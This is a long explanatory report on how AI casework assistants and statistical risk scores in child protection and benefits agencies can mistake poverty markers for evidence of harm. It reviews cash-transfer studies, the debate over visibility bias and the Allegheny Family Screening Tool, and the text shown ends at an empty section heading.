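# How AI casework assistants should handle risk signals that track poverty

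## What casework assistants do and why poverty complicates risk

A casework assistant is a large language model that helps a caseworker read, summarise, draft or reason about a case, while the caseworker makes the decisions. Child-protection agencies and benefits offices have started to use these assistants on files that include things that happen to people who are short of money, such as missed appointments, an unpaid electricity bill, an empty fridge or a string of earlier reports. Agencies treat many of these items as signs of risk. Some are, but others mostly show that a family is poor, and it is seldom clear from the file which is which.

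### From a hotline call to a removal

In the United States, a child-protection case usually starts with a call to a state or county hotline. In 2023, people who meet children through their work made more than 70% of the calls that agencies acted on, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Police and school staff made over half of these professionals' calls.

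Agency staff then screen the report, deciding whether anyone will investigate it. They can screen it out because it contains no allegation of abuse or neglect, gives them too little to act on, or belongs with another agency. If they accept it, an investigator typically visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. A formal finding that it does is called substantiation. Many states also have a gentler track, called "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family's needs and offers services without ruling on whether maltreatment occurred. Removal to foster care comes last and ordinarily needs a court's approval, either beforehand or soon after.

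Fewer cases remain at each stage of the child-welfare process. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post sharply critical of recent child-welfare reforms, takes its figures from the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, the official compilation of state data. In the fiscal year ending September 2024, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports ("referrals" in federal terms) and accepted 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. They found 532,228 children to be victims, or 15.8% of those who went through an investigation or alternative response. The recorded outcome for 56.2% was "unsubstantiated". Fewer children still are removed from home. Child Trends (2026) counts 169,045 who entered foster care in fiscal 2025. Neglect was a factor in 64% of removals and inadequate housing in 13%.

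Substantiation is less reliable than it looks in a case file. New Jersey reports 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine reports 15.4, but as Child Welfare Monitor points out, Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much abuse and neglect. States define maltreatment differently, require different levels of proof and divert different shares of families to alternative response. They also change their rules. Texas now requires both "blatant disregard" for the consequences and actual harm or immediate danger for a finding of neglect, and New York raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence". Several studies cited by Child Welfare Monitor found that a report alone predicts later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated report does. A line such as "two prior reports, unsubstantiated" therefore doesn't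 establish whether maltreatment occurred.

England uses other names for similar steps. A referral goes to the council's children's social care department, which may carry out an assessment, then open a formal enquiry under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, then hold a child protection conference. In a small number of cases, the council asks the family court for a care order.

### From a benefit claim to a fraud inquiry

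A claimant applies for benefits with proof of identity, income, rent and who lives in the household, and a caseworker checks the proof and decides whether the claimant is entitled to an award. In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, the agency interviews the household, normally has 30 days to decide, and grants benefits for a fixed period, after which the household must go through the process again. In the meantime, claimants must report certain changes, like a rise in earnings, and the agency checks their statements against other databases, such as employers' wage records.

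A mismatch between records, an anonymous tip or a flag from a statistical model can set off a review, in which the reviewer asks for documents and explanations. Often the matter ends there, or with a corrected award or a demand for repayment. A fraud inquiry goes further, because fraud requires that the claimant misled the agency on purpose. SNAP calls this an "intentional program violation", and a first one ordinarily disqualifies the person from benefits for a year. Yet a lie, a misread form and a clerk's typing error can all produce the same overpayment. People whose shifts change weekly, who move often or whose phones run out of credit have more chances to make innocent mistakes, and they have the least to fall back on if the payments stop.

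### Language models and risk scores

Agencies have used risk scores for years, and these older tools are easily confused with newer ones. A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a recorded outcome, such as a child's later removal. The model takes a fixed list of fields, for example the number of earlier reports and the parents' ages, and applies weights that its developers fitted to past cases. Identical fields always produce the same score. Researchers can compare the model's predictions with what agencies later recorded.

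A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then trained further to follow instructions. It takes in free text, including caseworkers' long narrative notes, and produces free text, such as a summary, a letter or an opinion about what to do. That makes it far more flexible than a risk score but much harder to check, since a summary has no single later outcome to compare it with. Its answer can change with the wording of the question and can include things that appear in none of the documents. The English care regulator, CQC, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI can "hallucinate" and present untrue information as fact.

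When the assistant summarises a file that includes a score from a risk tool, a number on a scale turns into a phrase like "high-risk family". That phrase can then be copied into later documents without the number or any explanation of what the score predicted.

### What agencies use assistants for

Most current uses are clerical, at least on the surface. The British government's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) lists transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. Its main example is a pilot in adult social care at Swindon Borough Council, where an AI tool cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5 and the assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. These figures measure time saved, but a shorter conversation about how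 somebody manages at home is not obviously a better one.

Some assistants go beyond clerical work and give advice. Staff at Peterborough council built one called Hey Geraldine around the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered more than 1,200 questions from colleagues. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families' cases open for too long. Because the case notes were so sensitive, the researchers used a model they could run locally, Llama 3.1, to pick out the notes that bore on the goals in a family's service plan. The tools could signal progress or a departure from the plan, but they failed at the points in a case that call for discretionary judgement grounded in social work training, which is where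 practitioners would have wanted support.

Even a summary can shape a decision if the caseworker reads it first. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who in the UK may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI-written summary to the referrals its caseworkers handle, about 1,200 a month. Illingworth (2026) found this in an official transparency record but found no published figure for how often the summaries are right (*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*).

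Official guidance came after councils had begun using the tools. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* describes a growing number of councils already adopting or testing AI for case notes when the British Association of Social Workers issued the first practice guidance in 2025. On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published the government's own guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It applies to children's and adults' social care in England and is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. It is mainly for local authorities, with a separate quick guide for practitioners, and covers principles of governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight as well as practical advice. The two departments describe it as a foundation and expect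 to add to it.

How far this has spread is uncertain. When the Department for Education called for evidence from councils in March 2026, it said it had limited information on how they were using AI in children's social care. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* noted that bias in commercial models may reinforce inequity and that awareness of the problem was low.

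### Neglect, hardship and harm

Poverty complicates risk assessment most in cases of neglect, which make up most of what agencies find. *Poverty and Child Neglect*, a review by Jones Harden and Berger (2025) for the Bipartisan Policy Center, reports that 74.3% of American child victims experienced neglect and more than 60% experienced only neglect. Neglect is a parent's failure to provide things such as food, clothing, shelter, supervision, schooling or medical care, whereas abuse is something a parent does. Scientists have no consensus on the definition beyond that core. State laws vary, tend to be vaguely worded, and often apply whether or not the parent intended the neglect.

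England's statutory guidance, reproduced in Norfolk LSCB's *5.22 Neglect*, describes neglect as a "persistent failure to meet a child's basic physical, emotional and/or psychological needs" that is likely to seriously impair the child's health or development. Requiring the failure to be persistent and the likely impairment to be serious narrows the definition considerably, but on any given day a parent who cannot afford food still looks much like one who does not bother to buy it.

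A national study that Jones Harden and Berger cite found that children from poor families were seven times more likely to be neglected than better-off children. Most poor children, however, are not maltreated. The vast majority of families that agencies deal with for neglect have some problem besides low income, most often substance abuse, mental illness or violence between partners. An assistant would therefore usually be wrong if it inferred neglect from poverty alone, or if it assumed that a family in a neglect case was merely poor.

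In this report, hardship means a lack of money, food, heating, housing, transport or childcare. A poverty marker is an item in a file that is more common among poor families, whether or not it indicates harm. Harm evidence is a fact about what happened to a person or is likely to happen, such as an injury or a small child left alone at night. An item can be both a poverty marker and harm evidence. Hunger, for example, is more common in poor homes and hurts the child who goes hungry. A proxy is a measured item used in place of an unmeasured one, such as receipt of benefits used in place of poverty.

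Confounding occurs when a marker is linked to harm wholly or partly because poverty is connected to both. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this link can be. Suppose 1,000 poor families and 1,000 better-off families have already been reported to an agency. Agencies later record harm in 20% of the poor families and 5% of the others, and a power cut makes no difference to either rate. The power has been cut off for 400 of the poor families and 20 of the better-off ones.

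| | Families | Later recorded harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut off | 420 | 81 | 19.3% |
| Power on | 1,580 | 169 | 10.7% |

Families without power look nearly twice as dangerous, even though the example is set up so that a power cut adds no information about risk once we know a family is poor. The 20% is also open to question, because poverty can affect what gets recorded as harm as well as how much harm there is. Real markers are rarely this simple, and a power cut may add some information beyond poverty, particularly in winter or with a baby in the house.

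### A nine-year-old without electricity

Suppose a school reports a nine-year-old who arrives hungry and in dirty clothes. The electricity company cut off the family's power three weeks ago. The agency closed two earlier reports without findings. The mother works nights, and a two-year-old also lives in the home. The agency's model gives the case a risk score of 17 out of 20. In version A, an adult neighbour sleeps in the home while the mother is at work. In version B, the two children are alone while she is at work. The versions are a matched pair, identical in every other way, so any difference in what an assistant writes about them should come from that one fact.

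An assistant can fail on version A by treating hardship as danger. The clothes, the power cut, the earlier reports and the score of 17 may be closer to one fact, poverty, counted four times. Washing clothes is hard without electricity, people report poor families more often, and the earlier reports may have raised the score. A fluent summary can easily present these as four separate warnings that form "a pattern of chronic neglect". If the caseworker then opens an investigation, that is an intrusive action, one that burdens or threatens the family. The Canadian agency in Moon and colleagues' study acknowledged that prolonged involvement is stressful for families and takes workers away from others who need them. An investigation also does not by itself restore the power. Money for the bill, food and a way to wash clothes would be supportive action, which the mother is free to refuse. The caseworker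 would still need to address the child's hunger and find out whether the neighbour is reliable.

In Version B, the assistant could make the opposite mistake and excuse danger as hardship. It might note that night-time childcare is expensive, that two earlier reports led to no findings and that scores like this one can reflect poverty, and then suggest a food bank. Even if each observation were correct, a two-year-old would still be spending the night with only a nine-year-old to deal with a fire, a fall or a stranger at the door. The mother's reasons matter when choosing a remedy, since paid childcare might end the danger without removing a child, but they do not reduce the danger tonight.

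In the file, the two versions differ only in what the school said about who sleeps in the home. Without that detail, the caseworker would see the same hunger, the same unpaid bill and the same 17 in both, and would have to ask who sleeps there.

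## Finding out why a risk signal tracks poverty

The file on the nine-year-old records hunger, a power cut, two earlier reports and a risk score of 17. All of these are more common among poor families, but not necessarily for the same reason. Poverty can leave a child cold and hungry, which can damage the child's health. A caseworker may record an empty fridge as "neglect" when the mother had no money to fill it. Neighbours and teachers may report a poor family for something nobody would have noticed in a richer one. Or a parent's addiction may have used up the rent money and left the child unsupervised. The caseworker's next step should depend on which of these explanations are true, and more than one can be true of the same family.

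### Four routes from poverty to a risk signal

The most obvious possibility is that hardship harms the child:

> low income → power cut → no heating or hot food → a cold, hungry or sick child

A lack of money can also harm children through its effect on their parents. Jones Harden and Berger describe how it adds to parents' stress, worsens their mental health and concentration, and makes their parenting harsher and less attentive, which can lead to abuse as well as neglect. If something like this has happened, the power cut is evidence about the child's condition, and it is urgent. The appropriate response is support, including a doctor if the cold or hunger has already done damage.

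Hardship can also end up in the file as neglect without anyone having asked whether it hurt the child:

> low income → power cut → an official records neglect

Some states exclude poverty alone from their definitions of neglect, but reporters and caseworkers may struggle to tell whether poverty is the only cause. An old finding of neglect may therefore reflect only that the family's power was off. The remedy is to check what the earlier worker saw. Even if the label is corrected, the family still needs help with the power bill.

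Visibility bias has a different shape:

> low income → more contact with people who report → more reports

Nothing in this causal chain affects the child. A similar bias arises when a teacher notices the same thing in two families and reports only the poor one. In either case, two earlier reports are good evidence that somebody was watching the family or was quick to call, but poor evidence of what the mother did. The caseworker should judge each report by what the caller observed and give little weight to the number of reports. A clean record is also less reassuring when officials rarely meet the family.

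Finally, poverty and harm may have a common cause:

> low income ← addiction or illness → harm to the child

A mother who drinks heavily may lose her job and fall behind on bills, and she may also sleep through her baby's crying. The unpaid bill is then a symptom of the drinking. It gives the caseworker a reason to look for the underlying problem, but paying it would not remove the danger to the baby. The baby needs a sober adult in the home right away, and the mother needs treatment. If she refuses treatment, an intrusive action may be justified.

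It can be hard to tell whether a signal is a common cause or a link in the first chain. Depression can lead to a parent losing a job, but Jones Harden and Berger also list financial strain as a significant risk factor for depression in parents. A case note that reads "Mother depressed, rent unpaid" fits both explanations, and money would do much more good if financial strain caused the depression.

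### What happens when families get more money

Poor mental health raises the chance of both poverty and maltreatment (Cancian, Slack and Yang, 2010), so comparing poor parents with better-off ones can't show whether hardship itself causes harm. To find that out, researchers need families whose incomes differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the families.

Researchers used an experiment that Wisconsin had already run. In the late 1990s the state wanted to let mothers on cash welfare keep all the child support that fathers paid, instead of holding part of it back, and federal rules required it to test the change by random assignment. Blumenthal's *Evidence in support of the causal role of income on child maltreatment* summarises the results for 13,065 mothers. Those who kept the full amount received on average only about $100 a year more than the others. Over the next two years they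 were about 10% less likely to have a child named in a report that the agency accepted for investigation. Because the mothers were assigned at random, addiction and illness should have been about equally common in the two groups, so a common cause cannot easily explain the difference.

A hundred dollars a year is about two dollars a week, a surprisingly small amount to have such a large effect. *Income and Child Maltreatment in Unmarried Families* (Berger, Font and colleagues, 2017) suggests that something besides income may have contributed. When a father's payments reach his children, he may get along better with their mother or see his children more often.

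The sums in Flint, Michigan, are far larger. In January 2024 a programme called Rx Kids began offering every expectant mother in the city, whatever her income, $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year. Nearly all of them take it. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2025) compared Flint with 21 other Michigan cities that had high poverty and large Black populations. In the three years before the programme, 21.7% of Flint's infants had a maltreatment allegation on record by six months of age. That share fell to 15.5% among babies born in 2024, while in the comparison cities it rose from 19.5% to 20.6%.

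The researchers weighted the comparison cities so that their earlier trend matched Flint's, and estimated that the programme lowered the allegation rate by 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 12.9. The interval is wide because only one city had the programme and there was only one year of births since it began. Neglect allegations fell by 3.6 points, other allegations by 3.4 and substantiated ones by 1.3, but any of these smaller changes could be due to chance. More babies than usual were born in Flint that year, which would lower the rate by itself, but the number of allegations also fell, by about 57. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Rx Kids program associated with significant reductions in infant maltreatment investigations*, a notice of the version published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, gives the same percentages but describes them as investigations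 rather than allegations, both of which are counts of what agencies heard or did.

Alaska pays every resident, children included, a yearly dividend from its oil fund. A child must be born by 31 December to qualify for the following autumn's payment, so a baby born in December gets a first dividend at about ten months old, while one born in January gets it at about 22 months. By age three, a child born in December 2013 had received $3,956, compared with $2,072 for a child born a month later. In *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) linked these payments to the child protection agency's records for children born over ten years. About 21% of the children had been reported to the agency by age three, and each extra $1,000 lowered that share by 2.0 percentage points.

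The Alaskan result is hard to explain away as poverty being mislabeled as neglect, because reports of physical abuse fell by 30%, compared with 10% for neglect. Having enough food at home removes one reason to allege neglect, but not a reason to allege physical abuse. The drop was also largest among reports that the agency had to respond to within 24 hours.

The table adds three studies that use accidents of tax and welfare policy in a similar way. Berger and colleagues used differences in the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, between states and over time. Their results come from the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Does increased income reduce child maltreatment?* Jones Harden and Berger report the other two studies. In California, Katherine Rittenhouse compared children whose birth dates entitled their parents to different tax refunds. In Denmark, Wildeman and Fallesen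 studied a cut in welfare payments.

| Place | Change in income | Reports and agency decisions | Outcomes closer to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | About $100 a year more | About 10% fewer mothers with an accepted report | None |
| Flint | $4,500 by six months of age | About a third fewer infants investigated | None |
| Alaska | $1,000 more | 10% fewer children reported and 15% fewer with a substantiated report by age three | Deaths by age five down about 30% |
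| 20 US cities, single mothers | $1,000 a year more | 8 to 10% fewer mothers investigated | Neglect, by mothers' own accounts, down 3 to 4%; no change in abuse |
| California | $1,000 more in the first year of life | 3% fewer investigations, 4% fewer substantiations, 8% fewer days in foster care by age three | None |
| Denmark | 30% less a month | 25% higher chance of foster care | None |

Nearly everything in the table is a report or an agency's decision, and the exceptions are weaker evidence than they look. In Alaska, Bullinger and colleagues counted deaths from any cause among children already known to the agency. Counting all deaths avoids relying on anyone to recognise maltreatment, but the fall was only about three deaths, which is very little evidence.

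The mothers' accounts have a different weakness, which is that even a careful research measure of neglect can partly measure hardship. Berger and colleagues measured neglect with 11 questions. Some were about whether the child had seen domestic violence, whether the mother had been too drunk or high to look after the child, and whether she had left the child alone when she should not have. Others were about whether the family had been homeless, had moved in with others to save money, or had lost its electricity or heating over an unpaid bill. More money makes those last three less likely almost by definition.

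Hospital visits are a closer measure of harm, though they still depend on a doctor recognising abuse. In Georgia, visits for abuse and neglect dipped after each child tax credit payment and returned to their earlier level after four days, according to *One Way to Help Prevent Child Abuse* (2023), an Undark essay by Bullinger. In Alaska, by contrast, reports did not drop in the weeks after the dividend arrived, yet the children who had received more money were still doing better at age three.

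Extra money might also reduce reports by making families less visible. A mother who no longer needs a food bank meets fewer people who might call the hotline. Bullinger and colleagues found that children whose families had received more money were more often in the care of a parent or relative, so fewer outsiders may have seen them, but they found no meaningful change in daycare attendance. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that income could change a family's contact with the agency without changing how the parents behave. They found that investigations fell by more than neglect did, which is consistent with visibility explaining part of the effect, but the two measures are too different to compare closely.

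The evidence that income affects reports is strong, and higher income probably also prevents some harm, especially neglect. CBPP's *Increasing Families' Incomes Helps Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement* also rates the evidence on neglect as the strongest and describes the estimates for physical abuse as generally smaller and less precise. An ongoing randomised trial in Illinois that gives money to families already involved with the child welfare system may provide better evidence. Published results from the two largest American cash experiments, Baby's First Years and the OpenResearch study, include some improvements in parenting but nothing on maltreatment.

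It is also easy to read too much into these averages when assessing a single case. In Alaska, $1,000 lowered the share of children with a report from about 21% to about 19%, so for most families who had a report, the money would not have prevented it.

### What investigators find alongside the hardship

If agencies often mistook plain poverty for neglect, many of their case files should show poverty and nothing else. In *What Does Child Protective Services Investigate as Neglect?*, Palmer and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in a representative sample of 295 neglect investigations in California in 2017, reading the caseworkers' narratives as well as the coded fields. The most common allegation was inadequate supervision (44%), followed by failure to protect the child (29%). Physical neglect, meaning inadequate food, housing or hygiene, accounted for only 14%, or about 40 cases.

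In 99% of the physical neglect investigations, the file contained another concern: substance use, domestic violence, mental illness, an allegation of abuse, or another kind of neglect such as abandonment. Of all the neglect investigations, 41% involved substance use, 21% domestic violence and 18% mental illness. Palmer and colleagues conclude that economic support is unlikely to be enough without treatment for these problems.

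This is good evidence that pure poverty cases are rare among investigations of physical neglect. It is weaker evidence about hotline calls, because screeners may already have turned away reports that described only poverty, such as an empty fridge. The further concerns are also not diagnoses. A caseworker might note that a mother "may be using" partly because people were watching her closely. A single review of case files also can't show whether a parent's drinking started before or after the debts. Jones Harden and Berger put the share of all neglect investigations with such a concern at more than 75%, so up to a quarter may not have one.

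These results are hard to compare with the income studies. Governments sometimes change families' incomes by lottery or by accident of birth date, which lets researchers isolate the effect of income, but researchers can't assign addiction at random. Jones Harden and Berger note that for most other risk factors, researchers have established only an association with maltreatment. One study they cite found that adults with an alcohol or drug disorder were 4.2 times as likely as others to report neglecting their children. That difference is much bigger than any in the income studies, but some of it may come from poverty or from whatever led to the disorder. So although the evidence for a causal effect is strongest for low income, another factor may have a larger effect.

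Poverty does little to distinguish one investigated family from another. In Wisconsin, 76% of families under investigation had received food assistance in the previous year, and 40% had no recorded earnings in at least one quarter. Because poverty is so common among these families, a caseworker can identify the children in danger far better from signs such as drinking, violence or a two-year-old left alone at night.

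### The dispute over visibility bias

Researchers disagree most about the extent to which poor families appear in agency records because more people are watching them. Jones Harden and Berger conclude that exposure to mandated reporters plays "at best, a very small role" in the disparities. They name Frank Edwards, Kelley Fong and Dorothy Roberts as holding the opposing view that the official numbers would fall substantially if agencies watched poor families less closely and stopped treating the circumstances of poverty as neglect.

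*Getting Eyes in the Home* bases its argument on Fong's fieldwork in Connecticut, where she observed investigations and interviewed mothers, investigators and the people who had made the reports. Teachers, doctors and other professionals mostly called because they wanted help for a family in difficulty that they could not provide themselves, and they saw the agency as able both to support parents and to put pressure on them. This was a more common reason than believing a child was in imminent danger or being legally obliged to report. Investigators often thought these cases did not need child protection. Nationally, 95% of investigated children remain at home afterwards, but the record of the investigation stays in the database and can count against the family next time. The mothers knew that the agency could take their children, and they became warier of the schools and clinics that had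 reported them.

Fong's interviews show how a professional can come to report a family when there is little danger. They cannot show how often that happens across a country, or whether the same professional would have reported a richer family.

The main statistical reply is *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017), which follows 825,763 children in 44 states for three years after a first report. If contact with services makes a family more likely to be reported again, the staff of those services should make an unusually large share of the later reports, but they did not. Among children reported again, mental health and social service staff were the only source for 9.0% of those whose families had received services after the first report and 7.4% of those whose families had not. Even if closer watching caused all of these reports, it could not have inflated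 the total by the 50% that some earlier researchers had assumed. Drake and colleagues estimate that for every 100 served children who would have had a new report anyway, extra visibility added four or five at three months and about two at three years.

The study is convincing about the narrow claim it tests. Every child in the data already had a report, so the study cannot show how families first come to an agency's notice, which is what Fong describes. It also compares served families with unserved ones, not poor families with rich ones, and both groups may have been under more scrutiny than families with no record.

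Kim, Drake and Jonson-Reid (2018), in *An examination of class-based visibility bias in national child maltreatment reporting*, address class more directly. They reason that if poverty leads to more reports by bringing families into contact with professionals, the professionals' share of all reports should rise with poverty. Jones Harden and Berger count this study among those that point to a very small effect. However, the test can miss the effect because poor families often live close to their neighbours. If neighbours also see and report more, the professionals' share can stay the same while both kinds of report increase.

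Contact can even reduce reporting. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment*, which reports a trial of home visits by nurses, describes two opposing effects. Nurses who visit every few weeks see more, but they may hold back from reporting a mother because they are already helping her or don't want to lose her trust. In the research the paper cites, these effects roughly cancelled out.

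Jones Harden and Berger report that when researchers ask people directly about maltreatment, the answers show income gaps similar to those in official records. This is perhaps the best argument against visibility bias, because if closer observation of poor families alone produced the official gap, self-reports should not show one. Yet there are also signs that observers miss harm in better-off homes. In *Psycho-social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, participants who recalled maltreatment that researchers had not recorded during their childhood came from families of higher social standing than those whose recollections matched the researchers' records.

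Much of the disagreement comes from people addressing different questions. There is good evidence against a large effect from extra contact with service staff after a first report, but much less evidence on whether people respond differently to the same facts. In experiments that use written cases, participants judge poor families more harshly, but Jones Harden and Berger know of no sound estimate of how often this happens with real reports. The professionals Fong describes, who call the hotline to get a family help, hardly fit either explanation. The need they saw was often real, but it would be a mistake to read their calls as evidence of danger.

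### Why the records cannot settle it

Agency records could exaggerate a real gap in harm between poor families and others. In an example with invented numbers, a child has come to harm in 8% of 1,000 poor families and 4% of 1,000 other families. Agencies record 60% of the true cases among the poor families and 40% among the others. Where no child was harmed, they wrongly record harm in 6% of the poor families and 2% of the others.

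| | Poor families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Child came to harm | 80 | 40 |
| Correct records of harm | 48 | 16 |
| False records of harm | 55 | 19 |
| All records of harm | 103 | 35 |
| Share of records that are correct | 46.5% | 45.5% |

Harm is twice as common in the poor families, but records of harm are 2.9 times as common. Among families in which nothing happened, poor ones are three times as likely as better-off ones to have a false record. The agency also misses 24 of the 40 harmed children in the better-off group. An auditor who checks records from each group against the facts would find about 46% correct in both, and may well conclude that the agency treats everyone alike. The check misses both problems because it covers only families that have records.

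Even perfect checking of every record would not reveal the true ratio. If harm occurred in 60 families in each group, and agencies caught 80% of it among the poor and 27% among the others, they would have the same 48 and 16 correct records. The true ratio would then be 1, and the recorded gap would come entirely from the difference in how much harm agencies caught. If agencies instead caught 60% in both groups, the same records would mean that harm occurred in 80 poor families and about 27 others, a ratio of 3. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much harm went unrecorded in each group.

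*Contamination in Observational Research on Child Maltreatment* observes that no single, precise standard for measuring maltreatment exists. Researchers have official reports, people's own memories and what parents admit to, and each leaves out something different. Jones, Drake and colleagues, in *Poverty Indicators in the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System*, find that the variables for economic distress in the only national file of maltreatment reports in the United States are implausible and substantially understate that distress. The file is therefore unreliable about both who was poor and who came to harm. A risk score fitted to such records can reproduce the distortion, in which case a high score doesn't independently confirm the reports behind it.

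### Questions that tell the routes apart

A caseworker considering one family is in some ways better placed than the researchers, because the caseworker can ask questions. These questions help work out which route, or mixture of routes, produced the signals in a file.

- What did somebody see or hear happen to the child? "Neglect" and "chaotic home" are conclusions, whereas "had eaten nothing since school lunch the day before" is an observation. If an earlier finding contains only conclusions, or only a description of the home, it may be hardship under another name.

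- Who made each report, and what did they want? The caseworker can ring the school and ask whether the teacher feared for the child's safety or hoped the family would get some help. Two callers who don't know each other and describe the same event are worth more than five calls that repeat one rumour. It also helps to ask how the caller came to see the problem, and whether they would have called about a family in a more expensive street.

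- In what order did things go wrong? If the mother's benefits stopped in March, the arrears began in April and the child first came to school hungry in May, lack of money is a likely cause. A relapse in January followed by a lost job in February suggests something else. Order is not proof, but a file summary that drops the dates removes one of the few clues available.

- What would still be wrong if somebody paid the bill today? In version A of the nine-year-old's case, perhaps nothing would, provided the neighbour is reliable and the child is eating again. In version B the lights would be on and two children would still be alone all night.

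- Has the hardship ever lifted before? Suppose a charity cleared the family's debts last winter. If the child then came to school fed and clean until the money ran out again, that is about as close as a single file gets to the Alaskan comparison. If nothing changed, the caseworker should look for a cause that the money did not reach, such as drinking, illness or a violent partner.

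## Reading a child-protection risk score

The questions above concern things that somebody saw, said or did, whereas the 17 out of 20 in the nine-year-old's file is a statistical model's calculation from records that public agencies already held. The score's meaning depends on which records the model used and what its developers built it to predict, and a file that gives only "risk score: 17/20" doesn't include either.

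The best-documented model of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it on its child-protection hotline since August 2016. Members of the research group that built it have since built similar tools for counties in Colorado.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, a hotline worker called a screener recommends whether to investigate, and the tool is meant to inform that recommendation. These discretionary reports made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

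Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain how they built the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. They used 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014, each with 451 variables about the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the report. To predict which children a court would remove from home within two years, they used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each variable a weight and drops those that add little. The final model kept 126 variables. To turn its predictions into scores, they ranked the children by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups. A child with a score of 20 is in the top 5%, and a child with a 17 ranks above about 80% of the others.

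The model ranks children moderately well. Given one child whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed, it gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a report names several children, the screener sees only the highest score among them. When that score is above 17 and a child in the home is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default and writes down why. The developers expected the protocol to apply to 24% of reports, although scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15% of children. The difference probably arises because each report takes its highest-scoring child, which gives large families more chances to score above 17.

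The model draws on several sets of county records, and some of them cover poor people much more fully than others.

| Records | First version | Second version | Who tends to appear in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Yes | Yes | Families that somebody has reported |
| Jail and juvenile probation | Yes | Yes | People whom the courts have dealt with |
| Mental health and addiction treatment | Yes | A few variables | Mostly people treated at public expense |
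| Cash welfare and food assistance | Yes | No | Families with low incomes |
| Births | No | Yes | Nearly all families with locally born children |

Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the welfare records because the records had changed over time and no longer matched the data used to build the first version, not out of concern for poor families. Dropping them does not remove poverty from the score, because other variables can serve as proxies for it. The second version still includes whether each person named in a report has ever used the county's mental health or addiction services, and how long ago. A depressed mother who sees a publicly funded counsellor appears in these records, but an equally depressed mother who sees a private therapist may not, so the model can give them different scores.

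### Removal is not the same as harm

Allegheny County has described its score in at least three ways. On an older version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county's Department of Human Services called it a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare". Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. On its current page about the tool, the department calls it the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Only the 2024 wording comes close to what the developers trained the model to predict, so an assistant that quotes the current page accurately could still mislead the caseworker.

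Whether a court removes a child depends partly on what happens to the child, but also on whether anybody notices, what the investigator concludes, whether a relative steps in and which judge hears the case. In the training data, a child harmed in secret is recorded the same way as one who stayed safely at home, and a child removed mainly because the family lost its housing is recorded the same way as one removed after a beating. The data include only families that the county investigated, so they provide no direct evidence about those that screeners turned away.

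Whether a child will be reported again is an even less direct measure of harm than whether the child will be removed. The first version of the tool contained a model for each and showed the higher score. The developers later dropped the re-report model because they realised that a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline, and that Black children are most over-represented at the initial call stage. Any visibility bias in who gets reported would have directly affected the score.

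The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) already lists the objection that the tool merely predicts what the agency will do. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the concern is valid, and they tested it by matching the scores with records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. After a high-risk report, the odds that a child would need hospital treatment for an injury were 1.73 times as high as after other reports, and 1.46 times as high for injuries that suggest abuse. The scores therefore carry some information about what happens to children as well as about what officials do.

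Even so, the test cannot separate danger from poverty. Poor children are injured more often for many reasons, including unsafe housing, so a score that measured only poverty could also predict injuries. The developers tried to rule out such explanations by checking whether the score also predicted cancer, which abuse does not cause. They found no strong link overall, but among children who were not Black, the odds of treatment for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injury. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but it does not support their conclusion that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries.

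### What the score leaves out

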